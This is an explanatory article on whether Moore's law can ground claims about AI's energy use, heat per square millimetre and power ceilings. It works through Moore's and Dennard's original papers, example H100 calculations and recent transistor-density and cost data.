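# Can Moore's law be used to argue about power consumption and energy per unit area in deep learning?

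## The claims in dispute and the quantities they mix

Moore's law is the projection that the number of components on a chip, at the lowest cost per component, doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore gave the interval as one year in 1965 and lengthened it to two in 1975. Most of the components are transistors, the electrical switches that make up processors. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, runs on chips with tens of billions of transistors and uses a great deal of electricity. People who write about this electricity use often cite Moore's law to predict how much energy AI will need, how hot its chips will run, or when power will run short.

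Critics object that Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip and does not cover power consumption. They say heat and power fall under Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. According to this rule, if a transistor's dimensions and voltages shrink by the same factor, power per unit area stays constant. That relationship broke down in the mid-2000s.

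*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, argues the opposite, that Moore's law depends on Dennard scaling. If this were strictly true, rising transistor counts would be evidence that Dennard scaling still held, and one could argue from those counts to energy. But the same post dates the halt of Dennard scaling to 2007, and TechSpot, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that transistor density kept increasing after further voltage cuts became impractical. The inference may have been sound for chips of the 1990s, but it needs separate support for the chips that run deep learning.

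### Four claims

Arguments from Moore's law to AI's energy use come in four common forms:

1. Moore's law keeps lowering the energy AI needs.
2. Moore's law makes AI chips hotter per unit area.
3. AI computing grows faster than Moore's law, so its power use must rise.
4. Moore's law is ending, so AI will hit an energy limit.

The claim that Moore's law saves energy usually appears in passing. TechSpot's article on chip heat mentions "the efficiency gains that Moore's Law once promised", but credits Dennard scaling with keeping power in check. Shankar and Reuther (2022), in *Trends in Energy Estimates for Computing in AI/Machine Learning Accelerators*, merged the two into one "geometrical scaling law (known as Moore's law or Dennard Scaling for geometry)" and attributed gains in energy efficiency to it, though they found those gains slowing. IO+'s *AI's energy wall and imec's plan to break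 through* applies the claim to the present, describing the response of imec, a Belgian chip research institute, as starting with "keep scaling" and an effort to extend Moore's law. Imec also plans to stack memory on top of logic, which saves energy by shortening the distance data travels and has little to do with transistor size.

The clearest example of the claim about heat is in a philosophy paper, David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad wrote that fitting ever more transistors into the same space had brought "massive increases in the amount of energy" that circuits need while they compute. He used this to explain why Moore's law is ending, and drew a lesson from its end about the limits of AI progress. Under an online digest of the paper, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a reader asked whether he meant that energy use had grown faster than computation,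 which the reader said would be incorrect. A reply pointed to the literature on heat dissipation. Thorstad's sentence could refer to either of two quantities. The reader had in mind the energy per calculation, which has fallen, and the reply concerned the heat given off per square millimetre, which has risen.

TechSpot gave details that Thorstad's sentence lacks, reporting imec simulations in which power density rises 12 to 15 percent between two future manufacturing generations at the same operating voltage. That forecast depends heavily on the voltage staying the same.

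The third claim is now common in business writing. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) says AI's demand for computing is growing at "more than twice the rate of Moore's law" and forecasts worldwide requirements of 200 gigawatts by 2030. The report defines Moore's law by the number of transistors on a circuit, but its chart compares demand with "chip efficiency". It also suggests that a car improving at the pace of Moore's law would do 2 million miles to the gallon, which treats the law as one about fuel economy. Tom's Hardware's *Bain says compute demand is outpacing capital* describes the comparison as one with transistor density. David Crawford of Bain made the comparison that a forecast in gigawatts requires when he said, in Data Centre Magazine's *The $800bn Gap*, that demand "is outpacing semiconductor efficiency".

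*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a standard test of energy use in machine learning, makes a related but more careful claim. It reports that results on the MLPerf training benchmark had improved 32-fold since 2018, whereas doubling every two years would have given about an eightfold improvement. It says this growth had "led us to surpass Moore's law" and then turns to rising concern about power consumption, but claims only that the two coincided. This is prudent because the paper attributes the speed-up partly to better algorithms and software, and a program that needs fewer steps can save energy as well as time.

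On the fourth claim, Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, described a "compute crisis" of unsustainable energy use and listed "Moore's Law and Dennard's Law" among the things reaching their limits. Several of them work for Normal Computing, a company with an interest in the alternative chips that the paper proposes. In the paper's account, power density rises because designers can no longer lower a transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on, in proportion to its size. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* reports a similar argument from the researcher Alex de Vries and others, who expect AI's growth to overwhelm any efficiency gains still to come from hardware near "the limits of Moore's law for chip feature sizes". *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, a policy brief from the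 Washington think tank CSIS, also predicts a power ceiling but keeps the two laws separate. It credits Moore's law with the growth in transistor counts and Dennard scaling with the lower voltages, and bases its forecast mainly on how quickly power can reach data centres.

### Chips, operations and training

A transistor passes or blocks current depending on the voltage on one of its terminals. Processors represent ones and zeros as high and low voltages, and every change between them uses a little energy, as the computer scientist Timothy Sherwood explained in Future Perfect's *Let's not panic about AI's energy use just yet*. A clock, a regular electrical pulse, sets the pace of these changes. A 1.8-gigahertz chip goes through 1.8 billion clock cycles a second.

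Manufacturers build transistors on silicon wafers and cut each wafer into dies. A package may hold several dies and some memory, and buyers treat the whole package as one chip, which often causes confusion about figures "per chip". A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N5 or N3. Node names once referred to a physical length on the transistor but no longer do.

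Deep learning arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s means operations per second. An accelerator is a chip built to do this arithmetic in bulk, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU. Its energy efficiency depends heavily on how many bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. Among the accelerators from 2012 to 2022 that Shankar and Reuther examined, the lowest energy per operation was 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) at 16 bits and 11 picojoules at 64 bits. A comparison of two chips that ignores the number format can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

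Training sets a model's numerical parameters by running large amounts of data through it. Inference is the use of the finished model. Shankar and Reuther describe training as a large upfront computation in 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, and inference as a smaller one that users repeat many times, generally in 16-bit numbers or shorter integers.

### Power, energy and area

Energy is an amount, measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. Power is the rate of using energy, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours, or about 2.5 million joules. The four claims mix four quantities based on these units.

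Energy per operation is the joules a chip uses divided by the operations it performs. Its inverse, operations per joule, is energy efficiency, which is the same as FLOP/s per watt. The claim that Moore's law saves energy is about energy per operation.

Power density, measured in watts per square millimetre, determines how hard a chip is to cool, so the claim about hotter chips is about power density. Energy per unit area, measured in joules per square millimetre, is meaningful only for a specified event or period, such as one clock cycle or a whole training run. Multiplying it by the number of such events per second gives power density.

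Total power is the power drawn by a whole installation, or by all AI computing together. It depends on how many chips are running and how much power each one draws. The claims about rising power use and a coming energy limit are about this total, not directly about how hot a given chip gets.

One identity connects the chip-level quantities:

power density = operations per second per square millimetre × joules per operation

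By definition, power is operations per second times joules per operation, and dividing both sides by the area gives power density. "Joules per operation" here is the chip's total energy use divided by the number of arithmetic operations, so it includes the energy for moving data and the energy lost to leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. The identity therefore always holds, provided that the power, the area and the operations all refer to the same equipment.

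### The Nvidia H100

Nvidia's H100 accelerator, for example, was introduced in 2022. Nvidia rates the version for large servers at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 700 watts, and its main die covers 814 square millimetres.

- Energy per operation: 700 W ÷ 989 trillion per second ≈ 0.71 picojoules.
- Operations per second per square millimetre: 989 trillion ÷ 814 ≈ 1.2 trillion.
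- Power density: 1.2 trillion × 0.71 picojoules ≈ 0.86 W per square millimetre, which is also 700 ÷ 814.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt in the same format, which agrees with the first result. For the same chip doing the same work, the energy per unit area is about half a nanojoule (half a billionth of a joule) per square millimetre in each cycle, at a clock of roughly 1.8 gigahertz, and about 3,100 joules per square millimetre over an hour.

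All of these are rated figures. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for suitably arranged calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The 700 watts is the thermal design power, the sustained power that the chip and its cooling are designed for, and Tschand and colleagues warn that such ratings often greatly overstate actual consumption. The 700 watts also covers the memory stacks beside the main die, so 0.86 watts per square millimetre is somewhat too high as an average for the die, although small areas within the die can run well above the average. Real programs seldom reach the rated speed. If an H100 drew 600 watts while running at half its rated speed, each operation would use 1.2 picojoules.

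The same multiplication gives the energy of a training run. Shankar and Reuther estimated 833 kilowatt-hours for a language model that needs 3 × 10^21 operations, assuming 1 picojoule per operation. Today's largest models need thousands of times as many operations. For the smaller job, one H100 at its rated speed would take 35 days and use about 590 kilowatt-hours. Thirty-five H100s, sharing the work perfectly, would finish in a day on the same energy while drawing 35 times the power. It is easy to get units wrong in such estimates. Shankar and Reuther compared their result with the monthly electricity use of "the city of Atlanta or Los Angeles", which they gave as about 700 kilowatt-hours, roughly what one household uses in a month.

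### Where transistor counts come in

The H100's main die has 80 billion transistors, and none of the calculations above used that number. Someone could bring it in by splitting the chip's power another way:

power density = transistors per square millimetre × clock cycles per second × average joules per transistor per cycle

For the H100 the last term is about 5 × 10^-18 joules, within the range of 2 × 10^-18 to 5 × 10^-17 that Shankar and Reuther report for the products they studied. The formula now includes transistor density, but it also includes an energy term that Moore's law does not determine. If a hypothetical successor had twice as many transistors on the same 814 square millimetres, the same clock speed and twice the operations per second, its power density and energy per operation would depend on how the energy of each transistor changed.

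| Average energy per transistor per cycle | Power density (W/mm²) | Energy per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Falls by a fifth | 1.38 | 0.57 |
| Stays the same | 1.72 | 0.71 |

All three rows satisfy Moore's law equally well. In the middle row, the new chip uses 20 percent less energy per operation but gives off 60 percent more heat per square millimetre. So the claims that chips are becoming more efficient and that they are becoming hotter can both be true of the same product.

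Forecasts of total power also require an assumption about energy per operation. If demand for computing doubled every year and operations per joule doubled every two years, total power would double every two years. If operations per joule did not improve, power would double every year. Bain's comparison with Moore's law gives the first result only if efficiency keeps pace with transistor counts. The prediction of an energy limit further assumes that energy per operation will stop falling once transistor counts stop rising, but designers can also reduce it by using shorter number formats or moving data shorter distances.

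## What Moore's law predicts

Transistor density is the only term in a chip's power density that Moore's law bears on. Even that connection is loose, because Moore projected the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip, and a manufacturer can raise that number by making the chip larger.

### The cheapest circuit

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the components business. Many customers still designed their own circuits from separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, had a reputation for being expensive. Moore said in a public conversation forty years later that he had wanted to get across that integrated circuits would be the way to make "inexpensive electronics" (transcribed in Microprocessor Report, 2005).

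Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, began with the cost per component. A simple circuit needs about the same piece of silicon and the same package however many components it has, so doubling the components nearly halves the cost of each. But larger circuits have more places for a defect, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. If a chip costs C to make, has N components and has yield Y, each component on a working chip costs C ÷ (N × Y). Doubling N lowers this cost as long as Y falls by less than half. Beyond that point, adding components raises the cost of each, so at any given time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost per component.

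In 1965, Moore put the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component at 50. He expected this number, which he called "the complexity for minimum component costs", to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. It had roughly doubled every year. His chart began with a single transistor in 1959, so six doublings gave 64 components in 1965 and sixteen gave 65,536 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he drew the original line through only five points.

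Moore's 1965 forecast gave no rate of improvement for speed or energy per operation, and it did not require smaller transistors. Moore calculated that manufacturers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. The forecast mainly required manufacturers to improve the yield of large circuits. This counts against the view on the blog The Shape of Code that Moore's law depends on Dennard scaling, although later growth did rely heavily on smaller transistors.

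People who check the law usually count transistors on the largest chips for sale, not on those with the lowest cost per component. In a later talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) justified this substitution by arguing that cost per component rises so steeply past the minimum that nobody would sell a circuit much more complex than the one at the minimum. The substitution depends on that assumption, which is now doubtful.

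### Moore's argument about heat

Moore's 1965 article discusses cost from its first lines and has a section headed "Heat problem", which Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* quotes correctly. Semiconductor Digest's *…twice the number of components won't appear on the next IC chip* therefore takes the strict reading too far when it claims that Moore never said anything about cost, speed or power consumption.

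In that section Moore asked whether it would be possible to remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip. He wrote that an ordinary fast computer of the time would "glow brightly" if it were shrunk to the volume of its components alone, but that integrated circuits would not, for two reasons. They are flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface available for cooling. Also, power goes mainly into charging and discharging the capacitance of the wiring and components whenever a signal changes, and a function that occupies a small area has less capacitance. Moore concluded that shrinking a circuit lets it run "at higher speed for the same power per unit area".

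Dennard's group reached nearly the same conclusion nine years later. But Moore gave no formula and did not mention voltage, and the result turned out to depend on it.

The passage is a side argument about feasibility, not part of the law. Moore had already made his projection and raised heat as a possible obstacle to it. After answering that objection, he wrote that industry would clearly be able to build such equipment and turned to whether it would pay. He attached no rate to power. If chips had become twice as hot and manufacturers had found a way to cool them, his forecast of 65,000 components would have been just as correct. Moore did connect shrinking with power per unit area, but the connection is a separate physical claim that can fail while the number of components keeps growing.

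### From one year to two

By 1975, the most complex chips had kept close to Moore's line. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) splits the growth in complexity since 1959 into three parts. Moore measured the first two and attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly better use of the space between components. The last column of the table converts his factors into doublings.

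| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer devices and circuits | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three together | about 65,000 | 16 |

Cleverness, meaning better packing of components on the chip, had contributed the most. The densest chip on Moore's chart was a charge-coupled device, a new type of memory whose storage cells sat side by side with almost no wasted space. Moore therefore thought that better packing could add at most another factor of four. After that, growth would come only from larger dies and finer lines, so he projected that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

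His own numbers supported a slightly faster rate. Without the contribution from cleverness, there would have been 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. In 1995 Moore said he should have drawn the line at that rate, starting immediately. He had delayed the change in rate by five years because he knew Intel was about to announce larger charge-coupled memories. Those memories never reached the market because alpha particles from the packaging material corrupted the stored bits.

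The 1975 paper does not mention power or heat, but it splits the growth in component counts into three sources, and the split matters for arguments about energy. Larger dies add components without reducing the energy each one uses. Cleverer layout saves energy only as far as it shortens wires or makes components smaller. The physical argument for lower energy applies most directly to finer dimensions, which accounted for a factor of 32 out of 65,000. The growth in component counts alone is therefore not enough to tell how much of it came with an energy saving.

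### Eighteen months and doubling performance

The popular version of Moore's law has a doubling time of 18 months. In his 2003 talk *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore said "I never said 18 months" and attributed the number to Dave House, an Intel colleague who had converted the growth in components into processor performance and concluded that performance grew somewhat faster. Smaller transistors in those years also switched faster, so new chips gained from both the higher transistor count and the higher speed. Moore's plot of Intel processors since 1971 showed performance doubling about every 20 months.

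The 18-month figure was later applied to transistor counts instead of performance. In *Keynote Transcript*, another Intel transcript, apparently from 1997, the host who introduced Moore joked that he had caught 18 fish one day and so settled on 18 months for the doubling of transistors on a die. eWeek's coverage of the 2003 talk also gave House's figure as a doubling of transistors. Scientific American's 1997 interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, instead went from device count to performance, describing the growth in devices on a chip "(and hence the potential power of a computer)". "Power" there means computing ability, not electrical power.

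The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling period. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives a factor of 32, while doubling every 18 months gives about 100. With an 18-month doubling, the gain in training results that Tschand and colleagues reported would have beaten Moore's law by a factor of two instead of four. Two years is the better figure for transistor counts, since the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) found that integration had doubled about every 24 months over the previous forty years.

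Moore contributed to the confusion about what his law means. In the 1995 talk, he said that "Moore's Law" had come to mean "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and that he hesitated to restrict the definition. He also described shrinking transistors as an exception to Murphy's law, because it improved speed, power consumption, reliability and cost all at once. This was a fair description of the industry in 1995. The claim that Moore's law keeps lowering AI's energy needs assumes that these improvements still come together, though they stopped doing so long ago.

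In 2003 component counts on Moore's charts were still rising on schedule, but he showed power on a separate chart, as one of the trends that threatened the others. Processors were giving off as much heat as a fairly bright light bulb, at power densities that engineers had once struggled to reach in transistors built to handle large currents. "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop", he said. Leakage worried him more, because its share of the power was rising on "a steep exponential". The industry's best way to limit power had been to lower the supply voltage. He suspected that this would stop at around one volt, though he added that he had been wrong about many other limits.

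### Density since 2020

People today apply Moore's law to transistors per unit area, transistors per chip or package, transistors per dollar, and performance. These four versions led to similar conclusions for decades, but they no longer do.

Transistor density on the newest process node usually stands in for the original law's count of transistors per chip. One reason, given in the 2021 post *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, is that counts per chip partly reflect what customers want, since die size is a commercial decision (a phone processor may cover 88 square millimetres and a data-centre GPU 826). The post estimated that density had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century, with no sign of a slowdown.

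Density has grown much more slowly since then. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, was selling chips from its N5 node in 2020. Its main 3-nanometre process, N3E, made whole chips 1.3 times as dense as N5 did, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. (The article's table gives the original N3 as the baseline, but N3E is slightly less dense than N3, so the baseline must be N5.) The next node, N2, entered volume production in 2025 and is somewhat more than 1.15 times as dense as the previous generation, according to TSMC's *Logic*. The last column in this table is the density of on-chip memory, in megabits per square millimetre.

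| Node | Year | Chip density (N5 = 1) | If density had doubled every two years | Memory density (Mb/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| N3E | 2023 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 32 |
| N2 | 2025 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 38 |

At this rate, density doubles about every eight and a half years. Even at the slower trend of one doubling every 2.5 years, density would have quadrupled by 2025.

Transistor density has grown somewhat faster if we count only logic, the circuits that compute, and leave out memory. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, from All About Industries, reports an estimate by the analysis firm TechInsights that N2's densest logic has around 313 million transistors per square millimetre, against 238 million for Intel's rival 18A process and 231 million for Samsung's. N5 had about 172 million, so logic density has risen roughly 1.8 times in five years. The N5 figure is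 inferred from a different analyst's work, and according to the article, such numbers depend strongly on the assumed mix of circuits.

Finished chips are usually less dense than their node allows. The processor in Apple's 2020 iPhones has 134 million transistors per square millimetre, 78 percent of N5's theoretical density, according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*. TSMC had advertised a 1.8-fold shrink from the previous node, but Apple got 1.49-fold. The H100, made on a related node, has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre.

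Apple's M1 laptop processor, another common reference point, has about 134 million transistors per square millimetre, based on WikiChip's figures of 16 billion transistors on 119 square millimetres. Online copies of *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective on the 2021 post, omit this density or print it as "227 transistors/mm²", which was almost certainly meant to be 2^27, or 134 million.

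The retrospective acknowledges a "stark lack of progress" since the M1, but notes that density has often fallen behind the trend just before a major new node. That defence was reasonable while N2 was still on its way, but N2 is now in full production. Sohail (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*, reported in July that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month. The gains expected after N2 are also modest. TSMC expects its A16 process to increase chip density by up to 10 percent over an improved N2, and A14, due in 2028, to increase logic density by a little over 20 percent over N2. By contrast, the company says its older N7 process has three times the logic density of N16.

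### Memory cells

Much of the shortfall comes from static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor die. The standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to hold one bit. AI accelerators devote a lot of area to SRAM because fetching data from outside the die is slow and uses more energy.

TSMC's SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres at the 7-nanometre node to 0.021 at N5. James, in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, found the cells no smaller in N3E than in N5. Reports disagree about N2. Tom's Hardware, writing before TSMC had presented its paper, gave a cell of about 0.0175 square micrometres, which would mean that shrinking had resumed. But Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, drew on a later TSMC presentation and reported that the cell was still 0.021 and that TSMC had raised the memory's density by reducing the control circuits around the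 cells.

The later report is more credible, and the arithmetic suggests how the smaller number arose. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, pointed out that cells filled only about 67 percent of a memory array at 7 nanometres, that the rest was overhead, and that the overhead changes from node to node. If cells still filled 67 percent of the array, 38 megabits per square millimetre would imply a cell of about 0.0175 square micrometres. With a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, they fill 80 percent. That kind of saving is hard to repeat, since cells can never fill more than the whole array. Lammers gives the total gain as 19 percent over two generations, from 32 megabits per square millimetre for N5 to 38.1.

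### Transistors per package

Transistor counts per package can grow without any gain in density. Apple's M1 has 16 billion transistors, and the M1 Ultra, released in 2022, has 114 billion. Wccftech's *M1 Ultra Has a Die Size That Is Eight Times the Size* explains that Apple got there by joining two large dies. A Moore's law chart of the two products would show a sevenfold rise, even though their transistors were from the same generation and had hardly changed.

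Imec plans to take this much further, with packages of close to a trillion transistors, as IO+ reported from a briefing by the institute. Moore allowed for something similar in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller functions "separately packaged and interconnected". But the two routes differ greatly in power consumption. Putting two identical dies in a package doubles its transistors and computing capacity, and roughly doubles its power. Energy per operation stays about the same, apart from any savings from moving data a shorter distance.

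### Transistors per dollar

Moore's argument centred on cost. In the 2003 talk he estimated that the average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar in 35 years.

The cost per transistor may have started to rise at the newest nodes. In February 2025, TSMC was rumoured to be planning to charge $30,000 for an N2 wafer. Jones, who writes for TechInsights, put the price of an N3 wafer thousands of dollars below $20,000. The rumoured price would therefore be more than 1.5 times as high for 1.15 times the density, so each transistor would cost at least 30 percent more. Jones doubted the rumour, and TechInsights' own estimate for N2 was lower. But if an N3 wafer cost $20,000, any N2 price above $23,000 would still make transistors more expensive, and the actual threshold is lower because N3 wafers cost less than that.

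By October, Hutcheson (2025) had concluded in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that wafer cost per unit area was rising faster than density. Hutcheson also works for TechInsights, so the two assessments are not independent, and both concern the leading edge, where AI chips compete for capacity. In 1995, Moore already expected money to set the pace of progress from then on, noting that a piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million.

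Rising transistor costs undermine the original law more than slow density growth does. Moore could use the most complex chips to estimate the component count with the lowest cost per component, because no one would pay for much more complexity than that. Buyers of AI accelerators now pay for much more. If the newest node no longer has the cheapest transistors, the component counts of its largest chips reflect what customers are willing to spend, and the lowest-cost count could have stopped growing.

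### Whether Moore's law is dead

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has repeatedly declared Moore's law dead. Luc Van den hove of imec told the September 2025 briefing that demand for AI was creating an "enormous push to extend Moore's law". Each has a commercial reason for his view, because Nvidia sells improvements in chip design and software, while imec develops the manufacturing techniques that make transistors smaller.

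They also mean different things by "Moore's law". Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* distinguishes the law itself, under which density is still rising, though more slowly, from "Moore's Precept", the expectation among software makers that processors will soon be fast enough for whatever they have in mind. Huang's statements make most sense as a denial of the precept. Hutcheson says that only the use of scaling to lower cost has ended, and still applies the name to the use of scaling to add value. Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who coined the term, thought that the law was "really about people's belief in the future". It is hard to see what evidence could count against the law under Mead's definition.

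The loosest version of Moore's law is about performance, and it has held up best. The 2021 post found that GPUs delivered roughly 500 to 1,000 operations per second for each transistor in 32-bit arithmetic. This ratio changed little over time, so performance followed transistor counts. The H100 delivers about 12,000 per transistor in the 16-bit format, because it has specialised circuits for neural network calculations and works with shorter numbers. The retrospective concluded that AI performance had risen so fast that the contribution of transistor scaling was "lost in the noise". Someone who judged Moore's law by the speed of AI chips would therefore conclude that it was holding up very well during a five-year period in which transistor density rose by only half.

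## How Dennard scaling kept power per unit area constant

In 1974, Dennard's group at IBM supplied the formula and the voltage condition missing from Moore's remark about heat. Their result depends on the energy a transistor uses when it switches.

### The energy of one switch

All modern processors use field-effect transistors. Each transistor has two terminals, the source and the drain, separated by a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel on a thin layer of insulator. Raising the gate's voltage draws electrons into the channel, and above the threshold voltage there are enough for a substantial current to flow between source and drain.

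Most processor designers moved to CMOS circuits by the mid-1980s. A CMOS circuit pairs two types of transistor. One connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is low, and the other connects it to ground when the input is high. A wire runs from the output to the gates of other transistors. The wire and gates together act as a capacitor, and their capacitance C is the charge they hold per volt.

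Raising the output from zero to the supply voltage V takes an energy of CV², because the power supply delivers a charge of C × V at a voltage of V. Half of this energy is stored on the wire and gates, and the other half turns into heat in the transistor that connects them to the supply. When the output drops back to zero, the stored half turns into heat in the other transistor. One full cycle therefore uses CV², as Kogge's lecture slides *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (2011) show. A weaker transistor takes longer to move the charge but gives off the same heat.

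Voltage is squared in the formula because a lower voltage reduces both the amount of charge and the energy that each unit of charge carries. Halving the voltage therefore cuts the switching energy to a quarter, while halving the capacitance only cuts it to half.

A circuit's power is then α × f × C × V², where f is the clock speed and α is the share of clock cycles in which the circuit switches. Most circuits on a chip don't switch in most cycles, so the average energy per transistor per cycle is much lower than the energy of one switch.

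### The 1974 derivation

The idea came out of a search for cheap memory. Critchlow (1999), in *MOSFET Scaling*, recalled that in 1970 IBM's managers asked his department for a semiconductor memory at a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousand times cheaper than the main memory of the time. This meant shrinking the features on the chip from about 5 micrometres to 1. Critchlow and Dennard, who reported to him, decided to scale down a transistor they already understood, which could run at up to 20 volts. They wanted to keep the electric field (voltage divided by distance) the same so that the smaller transistor would be just as reliable. Within days, Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen worked out the theory.

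In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) scaled transistors using a single factor, κ. They divided all the dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator, and all the voltages by κ. They multiplied the doping, the concentration of impurities in the silicon, by κ.

The doping has to rise so that the depletion regions, the areas around the source and drain that contain almost no mobile charge, shrink along with the transistor. If these regions spread too far under the gate of a short transistor, it turns on at too low a voltage. Their width varies roughly with the square root of voltage divided by doping, so dividing the voltage by κ and multiplying the doping by κ divides the width by κ.

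The rest follows by arithmetic:

- Current falls by κ. It is proportional to the channel's width divided by its length, which does not change, and to the voltage squared divided by the insulator's thickness. The voltage squared falls by κ² and the thickness by κ.
- Capacitance falls by κ. The area of each gate and wire falls by κ², but a thinner insulator raises the capacitance per unit area by κ.
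- Delay, the time a circuit takes to switch, falls by κ. The charge to move is C × V, which falls by κ², while the current that moves it falls by κ. The clock can therefore run κ times faster.
- Power per circuit, which is voltage times current, falls by κ².
- Circuits per unit area rise by κ², because each one is κ times smaller in both directions.
- Power density is circuits per unit area times power per circuit, or κ² × 1/κ² = 1.

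Dennard and colleagues concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

They calculated power as voltage times current because the circuits of that time drew current even while holding a value. The Shape of Code gives the equivalent calculation for circuits that use power only when they switch. Capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed changes by 1/κ × 1/κ² × κ, which is again 1/κ², so the result also holds for CMOS.

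Critchlow worked through the example of κ = 5, the shrink that IBM was attempting. A chip of the same size would hold 25 times as many circuits and run 5 times as fast on the same power. Manufacturers shrink in smaller steps. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the typical factor between generations has been 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of circuits in the same area.

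| Quantity | Change | κ = 1.4 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, voltage, current, capacitance, delay | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Clock speed | κ | 1.4 | 5 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Circuits per unit area | κ² | 1.96 | 25 |
| Power density | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Energy per unit area per clock cycle | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.2 |

With κ = 5, the chip can do 25 × 5 = 125 times as many operations per second, and each takes 1/125 of the energy. In general, operations per second per square millimetre rise by a factor of κ³ and energy per operation falls by the same factor, so their product, the power density, does not change.

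### Energy per unit area

Under Dennard scaling, energy per unit area per clock cycle falls by a factor of κ with each shrink. The energy of one switch, CV², falls by a factor of κ³, because capacitance falls by κ and voltage squared by κ². Each square millimetre holds κ² times as many circuits, so its energy per clock cycle is κ² × 1/κ³ = 1/κ of what it was.

Under Dennard scaling, power density stays constant only because the clock runs κ times faster. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) writes power density as the product of circuits per unit area, capacitance per circuit, clock speed and supply voltage squared. These change by κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ², which equals 1. If clock speed stayed fixed, power density would fall by a factor of κ.

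Keeping the clock speed the same would therefore give a cooler chip. If Dennard scaling had still applied to the hypothetical successor to Nvidia's H100, with twice the transistors in the same area, the energy per transistor per cycle would have fallen by a factor of about 2.8. At the same clock speed, the power density would have dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 watts per square millimetre. Raising the clock from 1.8 to 2.5 gigahertz would have brought it back to 0.86.

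For a fixed amount of computation, such as one training run, energy per unit area falls faster still. A chip of the same size finishes the job κ³ times sooner at the same power, so each square millimetre gives off 1/κ³ as much heat for the job. Dennard scaling kept energy per unit area constant only for a fixed length of time.

### What the IBM group tested

Dennard and colleagues made two sets of transistors, one with a gate insulator 100 nanometres thick and the other with 20 nanometres, so the scaling factor κ was 5. They measured current at a range of voltages, and the two sets of curves nearly matched when the voltage and current scales for the smaller transistor were both reduced by a factor of five. The threshold voltage also fell by a factor of five. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they were unsure of the channel length. Larger test transistors on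 the same chip showed that heavier doping made electrons about 10 percent less mobile, a small departure from the theory.

These were measurements of single transistors. The group used the theory to calculate the effects on speed, power and heat in whole circuits, and did not measure the power density of a chip. Critchlow reports that Dennard and Hwa Yu, another IBM team member, then led an effort that had shrunk a working memory chip from a 3.75-micrometre design to a 1.25-micrometre one by 1975. The smaller chip showed that a complex circuit could still work after being shrunk.

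Dennard first presented the results at a conference in Washington in 1972. He later wrote that his 20-nanometre insulator drew a lot of laughter, because many engineers at the time thought 100 nanometres was close to the thinnest that was practical.

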